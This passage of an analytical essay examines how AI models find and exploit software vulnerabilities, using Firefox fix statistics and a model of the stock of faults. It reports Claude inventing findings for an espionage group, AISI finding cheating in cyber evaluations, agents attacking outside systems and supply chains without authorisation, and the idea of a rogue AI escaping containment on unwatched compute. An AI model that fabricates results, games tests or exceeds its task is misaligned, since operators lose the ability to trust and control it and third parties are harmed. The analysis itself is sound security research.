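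Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself, but its grading was fairly strict. A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a random secret it should not have been able to reach and failed on the patched version. The tests covered just one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. More than half the patches in each group yielded no exploit, and Opus 4.8, a less capable model, produced only two for Firefox and none for Windows.

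Owners have good reasons to delay updates. Axios points out that many fixes require downtime, and that companies often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused crashes of this kind. Bad software therefore helps attackers both by containing the vulnerability and by making owners afraid to install the fix right away.

Many attackers do not need a new vulnerability or even a recent patch. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that exploits old weaknesses. This fits the view that faults reflect cost, and suggests that owners who have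 saved the most on security will suffer first.

### Invented findings and closed routes

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have login details that did not work. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down, but they still broke into a few of their targets.

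An invented finding matters less when someone can easily check it. A memory fault makes a program crash in a recognisable way, so a simple tool can confirm it. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. A flaw in a program's logic, such as a way to log in without a password, may cause no crash, and Carlini and colleagues admit that they cannot confirm such findings as reliably. Checking a finding on someone else's live network can also be risky, because trying an invented password may leave a trace.

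False findings have also hurt defenders. Mozilla says that until early 2026, open-source developers knew AI-written security reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Anyone could generate a plausible report in moments, but a developer might need hours to show it was wrong. Here the AI's unreliability made software less safe by taking up the time of people who fix vulnerabilities. Mozilla's own early trials with older models produced too many false alarms to be useful. The results improved when it let newer models write and run tests to rule out wrong guesses.

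Good design stopped some attacks altogether. Security researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects get their behaviour. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter the templates in its privileged part, rather than fixing each case separately. In the logs of the AI searches, its engineers found many attempts to use this route, which the change had defeated. Anderson had this kind of change in mind when he suggested that one fix might remove a whole class of bugs.

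Layered defences also held in parts of Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview found several faults in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also found, but could not exploit, a fault in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps programs from different customers apart on a shared computer. This second failure matters more than most because AI developers may rely on the same kind of software to confine a model.

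These defences have limits. In one case Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to combine a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a further attack on the operating system, producing a web page that could give an attacker access to the innermost layer of a visitor's computer. Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they merely make an attack tedious, because a model can keep working through tedious steps, while hard barriers should keep their value. Their examples of hard barriers include the random placement of the operating system's code in memory. This is a little surprising, since the model got past that defence by using an extra vulnerability to locate the code.

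Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber skills, so evaluators need to check how a model achieved a high score.

### With and without instructions

In all these tests, and in the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists its own incident among several in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. In 2026 some agents reached real outside systems without authorisation. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These agents were mostly exceeding a task that a person had given them, rather than pursuing a harmful aim of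 their own like the AI that Lanier imagined. Even so, a plan to contain AI cannot assume that a model will attack only when asked.

An AI acting on its own initiative would need the same technical skill but would lack some of the help that these tests provided. Nobody would turn off its safeguards, set up a copy of the target for it to practise on, or check its findings before it relied on them. It would also need computing power that the owner was not watching closely. A thousand-run search through an operating system might be hard to hide, but the roughly $2,000 that each of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost could easily go unnoticed in a large company's computing bill.

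## Whether exploitable faults are running out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) suggested that attackers could eventually run out of faults to exploit. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in it that "the defects are finite", and he thought defenders would soon be able to find them all. If defenders found the faults in most software and fixed them everywhere, a capable AI would lose the openings that worry Lanier's critics.

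Holley writes that browser makers had long fought attackers to a draw. Browser makers tried to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers, because they did not expect to remove every exploitable fault. Fuzzing found many faults but covered some parts of the code poorly, and finding the rest took scarce experts who could reason through the source code. This gave attackers an advantage, since they could spend months of expert work looking for one fault while defenders had to cover the whole program. A model that can find whatever an expert can find removes that advantage by making every fault cheap to find.

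Some commentators expect future models to find new kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand. Holley doubts this, because Firefox is built in modules that people can reason about, and an elite human researcher could have found every bug that Mythos Preview had found in it. But he admits in a footnote that programs may outgrow human understanding as AI writes more of them, and that bugs might then become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

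Any program has a finite number of faults at a given moment. But programmers keep changing Firefox, so Holley's conclusion depends on whether they remove faults faster than they add them.

### Firefox since April

Mozilla's monthly chart counts security fixes of every severity, regardless of who found the fault. There were 258 fixes in 2025, with between 17 and 31 each month. In 2026 there were 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, which was slightly more than in the previous 15 months combined.

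Mythos Preview found 271 of April's faults, all of them fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods such as fuzzing. Without Mozilla's AI searches, April would still have had about 78 fixes, more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Some outsiders may also have used AI.

Flyingpenguin's blog post *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* questioned the figure of 271 because only three of the public vulnerability entries (CVEs) for Firefox 150 credited Claude. Mozilla later explained that it had grouped the bugs it found internally under three other "rollup" CVEs, which together covered 316 bugs. The three that credited Claude were for bugs Anthropic had reported earlier. This resolves the apparent contradiction, although the public still has only Mozilla's account of which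 tool found which bug.

The rollups also make it hard to tell how many faults later releases fixed. Mozilla (2026) individually listed 28 faults for Firefox 151 in May, 37 for Firefox 152 in June and 60 for Firefox 153 in July, and added three rollups each time. Mondoo's *MFSA-2026-46* (2026), a security vendor's copy of the May advisory, has 155 references, which appear to be mostly links to separate bug reports. One of the June rollups covers 50 bugs, according to Secualive's *CVE 2026 12326*.

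By October Mozilla had stopped using rollups for these bugs. Every bug now gets its own advisory, according to a note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 fixes in Firefox 159, Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) more than 100 in Firefox 160, and IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* 110 in Firefox 161.

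| Period or release | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 258 | 5 |
| January 2026 | 25 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 61 | 15 |
| March 2026 | 76 | 17 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 99 |
| Firefox 151 (19 May) | About 150 | About 38 |
| Firefox 152 (16 June) | More than 87 | More than 21 |
| Firefox 153 (21 July) | More than 60 | More than 12 |
| Firefox 159 (27 October) | 167 | 84 |
| Firefox 160 (10 November) | More than 100 | More than 50 |
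| Firefox 161 (24 November) | 110 | 55 |

For individual releases, the last column gives the number of fixes divided by the weeks since the previous main release. It leaves out fixes in smaller updates, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* warns against comparing the 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159 with the counts for earlier versions, because Mozilla changed its counting method. The warning is right for CVE counts, but Mozilla's April total already included each bug inside the rollups, so that total should be roughly comparable with the autumn figures. The low figures for June and July are minimums, because nobody outside Mozilla can tell from the advisories how many bugs the remaining rollups covered.

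Firefox does not seem to be running out of faults so far. The rate of fixes fell after April, but in November Mozilla was still fixing about ten times as many faults a week as in 2025, and more than in the May release. The share it rated as high severity also barely changed: 66 per cent of the 271 faults Mythos Preview found, and 65 per cent of those fixed in Firefox 159.

However, more people were looking for faults. OpenAI researcher Amy Burnett had three entries in the July advisory and nine in the Firefox 158 advisory. OpenAI had 41 in the Firefox 159 advisory, 34 of them credited to its AI agent, Codex Security. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model found 81 vulnerabilities, some of which may be among the 41. A high count could therefore mean that many faults remain, or that better searchers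 are removing them faster than before.

Dangerous faults can also remain after a large clean-up. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's faults. On 14 July, Mozilla (2026) fixed two critical ones for which exploit code was already public, though it knew of no attacks that used them.

### Chrome and curl

Chrome had a similar surge. Root.cz's *Chrome díky AI opravil přes tisíc bezpečnostních chyb ve dvou vydáních* reports that versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Most of the discoveries involved AI. Google's reward programme for outside researchers also received more reports in March 2026 than in all of 2025.

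The surge has been harder on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its June release fixed more CVEs than any earlier one, including a fault dating from March 2001, according to a SecurityWeek report quoted in Tux Machines' *Web Browsers and Mail Clients* (2026). By then curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had announced that the project would accept vulnerability reports in July only from senders with a paid support contract. He said the team had been under huge pressure for about four months and needed a rest. He also said, "We do not expect this deluge to be over," as quoted in Tux Machines' *Web Browsers/Clients* (2026).

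In July, an outsider who found a fault in curl could exploit it but generally could not report it to the project. Stenberg's decision was understandable, but it shows that finding faults faster doesn't help defenders who cannot keep up with the reports.

### An older dispute about depletion

Long before AI could find vulnerabilities, researchers debated whether fixing them depletes the supply. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) examined public vulnerability records and found no clear evidence that the supply was shrinking. This mattered because attackers can use a published fix against people who have not updated. If the supply is so large that attackers would probably never have found a particular fault, finding and publishing it may do more harm than good.

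Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported vulnerability had entered the code. About 62 per cent were already in the first version. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, which suggests that the supply was shrinking, though slowly, since their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

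The two results do not really conflict. Rescorla looked for an improvement in public data on many products, where a modest one might not show, while Ozment and Schechter followed the code of a single project, OpenBSD, with an unusually strong focus on security. Even OpenBSD was far from running out of faults. In 1998, about when their study period began, it had added the feature containing the 27-year-old fault that Mythos Preview later found.

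Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits. It estimated that these vulnerabilities stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after first discovery, and that outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile in a typical year. If two groups search the same software and seldom find the same faults, there are probably many faults to find. That supports Rescorla, although the collection's owners may have been especially good at finding faults that others would miss.

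### A model of the stock

These findings fit together in a simple model. Suppose that each month a program gains *a* exploitable faults and its makers remove a fraction *f* of the existing stock. A stock of *S* faults stops changing when the number removed, *fS*, equals the number added, *a*, so the stock settles at *a*/*f*. If ten faults arrive each month and the makers remove 1 per cent of the stock, it settles at 1,000.

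The older studies suggest that 1 per cent was about right. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, an average life of 6.9 years implies that people find about 1.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities each month. OpenBSD's median of at least 2.6 years implies no more than about 2.2 per cent.

Suppose AI doubles the number of new faults to 20 a month but raises the removal rate tenfold, to 10 per cent a month. The stock will settle at 200, a fifth of its old level. AI could therefore add many more faults and still make software safer, as long as it speeds up removal by a larger factor. The stock will fall gradually, because each month closes only a tenth of the remaining gap.

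| Month after the change | Stock at the start of the month | Faults fixed during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 672 | 67 |
| 12 | 451 | 45 |
| 24 | 271 | 27 |
| Long run | 200 | 20 |

The number of fixes jumps at once and then falls, but it never returns to the old level. In the long run, the makers fix 20 faults a month because 20 new ones arrive each month. A steady number of fixes therefore reflects how fast faults are arriving and is almost no guide to how many remain.

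The model can also be applied to Firefox. If the number of faults in Firefox held steady in 2025, with about 21 arriving and 1.2 per cent being removed each month, there were about 1,800. April's 423 fixes would then have removed almost a quarter of them. If Mozilla had kept removing the same fraction each month, it would have made about 80 fixes in November, but it made more than 210. So there were probably many more than 1,800 faults to begin with, or new ones were arriving faster than 21 a month, or the searches were still improving. The estimate is crude, partly because Mozilla's count includes security bugs that may not be exploitable.

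The model's main weakness is that it treats all faults as equally easy to find. Suppose two of the 20 new faults each month are so obscure that people remove only 0.1 per cent of them each month. Even if there were none at the start, after ten years there would be about 226, more than all the other faults combined. They would hardly show up in the count of fixes. A better AI model might then find many of them within weeks, which would benefit defenders if they used it first.

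If the number of exploitable faults falls from 1,000 to 200, an attacker who needs only one must search about five times as long. That may be little trouble for an AI, so the danger may fall by less than four-fifths. The same proportional reduction matters more in a small component, such as a sandbox, because it could leave no exploitable faults. If the expected number there fell from five to one, and faults occurred independently, the chance of having none would rise from less than 1 per cent to about 37 per cent.

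### How many new faults AI adds

Most measurements of AI-written code come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, and 45 per cent of the resulting samples contained a vulnerability. But Veracode chose tasks that were easy to complete insecurely, so this is not the fault rate of ordinary AI-written code. It also did not give the tasks to human programmers for comparison.

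CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) did make that comparison, using 470 proposed changes to open-source programs, and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, and its count covers all kinds of problems, not just vulnerabilities. Both reports predate the models of 2026. Shafique and colleagues found fewer memory errors but more hangs in AI-written utilities. This suggests that AI could add more faults but fewer dangerous ones, because a hang usually only stops a program.

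The amount of code may matter more than its quality. The AI translation of Bun produced about a million lines in 11 days. If AI-written code had 1.7 times as many faults per line as human-written code, and AI also doubled the amount of code written, there would be 3.4 times as many new faults. If faults were removed ten times faster, the number remaining would still settle at about a third of its old level, but it would grow if they were removed only three times faster.

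Even well-run software projects keep adding code that could contain new faults. Mynavi News reports that the Firefox release of 10 November, which had more than 100 security fixes, also let the browser play more kinds of MKV video file. The code that handles them must read files made by strangers, like the FFmpeg code in which Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old fault.

AI can also catch faults before they reach users. In May, Mozilla was planning to run its AI search on each change to Firefox as programmers added it. If such checks caught half of the new faults, programmers could write twice as much code without releasing more faults. Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, though they think attackers could have it first.

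### Who can fix what AI finds

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 per cent of the faults the model had found were still unfixed. The search had begun only weeks before, so this does not show that they will stay unfixed. But fixes may continue to be slow, because Anthropic's contractors check every report by hand before it is sent, to avoid swamping maintainers. Carlini and colleagues say they may eventually have to relax this rule, which would get reports out faster but leave more of the checking to maintainers like Stenberg.

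The first large batch of AI findings in Firefox went much better. Anthropic sent Mozilla reports with small test cases that reproduced each bug, and Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. The later effort with Mythos Preview still needed code from more than 100 people, many of whom worked long days.

The model's assumption that makers remove a constant fraction of the stock of faults doesn't hold for a small project, because it can fix only a limited number each month. If a team can fix at most 15 faults a month and 20 new ones arrive, the stock grows by at least five a month, however many AI finds. AI might help by writing the fixes, but Lawson found that its patches were piecemeal, and SQLite's developers refuse them.

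Firefox is therefore a poor guide to software in general. heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two* expresses doubt that all software will get the same treatment, which Holley's vision would require. Even curl is better off than many programs, because an active and experienced developer reads its reports, while an unmaintained program has nobody to read them.

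### Machines that nobody updates

Fixing a fault in the source code removes it only from machines that receive the update. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming "the defenders can patch" and get the fixes to users quickly. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox has since moved to a new version every two weeks, partly to get fixes to users sooner.

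Faster releases don't help computers that can no longer run the new version. Firefox 159 does not work on Windows 8.1, macOS 10.14 or anything older. Mozilla directs people with those systems to an older edition, Firefox ESR 115, which it will update only until March 2027. One of the rollups in May's advisory covered memory bugs that were present in ESR 115 as well as in a later long-term edition and the current Firefox. After March 2027, when Mozilla fixes such a bug in newer editions, attackers will be able to learn about it from the fix, and it will remain on every computer still running ESR 115.

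In the stock-and-flow model, a machine like this keeps the same set of faults because nobody changes its code, and the share that attackers know about can only rise. Ablon and Bogart call vulnerabilities in abandoned software "immortal". AI makes them easier to exploit. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits.

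The latest version of Firefox could therefore run out of exploitable faults long before the world's computers did. An AI trying to break into a particular well-run company might find few openings, while one willing to take over anyone's machines would still find plenty.

### Data that would decide the question

A high count of fixes could mean that the software has many faults or that people searched hard for them. Fisheries scientists face the same problem, because a bigger catch may only mean that more boats went out, so they measure the catch for a given amount of effort. Software makers could do something similar. Mozilla could run the same AI model, with the same instructions and budget, on each new version of Firefox. If the model found fewer faults each time, there would be fewer left that it could find. Running a newer model on the same version would show how many faults the old one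 had missed.

The overlap between two independent searches would give an estimate of the total number of faults. Suppose one team finds 200 faults in a version of Firefox and another finds 80. If the first team also found 40 of those 80, it has probably found about half of all the faults, so the total is about 400. If only four faults are on both lists, the estimate rises to 4,000. Both teams will tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Mozilla and OpenAI have both been searching Firefox, so they may already have much of the data for this calculation. The public advisories don't provide it, because they usually name whoever gets credit for a fault and not everyone who found it.

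The age of each fault would be the most direct evidence of whether new faults are replacing the ones that get fixed. Mozilla's published examples from April included faults that were 15 and 20 years old, which must have come from the old stock. Ozment and Schechter dated OpenBSD's vulnerabilities by tracing them through its past versions, and Mozilla could do the same for each month's fixes. If nearly all the faults found in 2028 were less than a year old, there would be few old faults left that the tools of that time could find, and Firefox's security would depend mainly on how carefully people and AI wrote new code. If Mozilla were still finding dozens of 20-year-old faults, the supply that Holley described as finite would have been very large.
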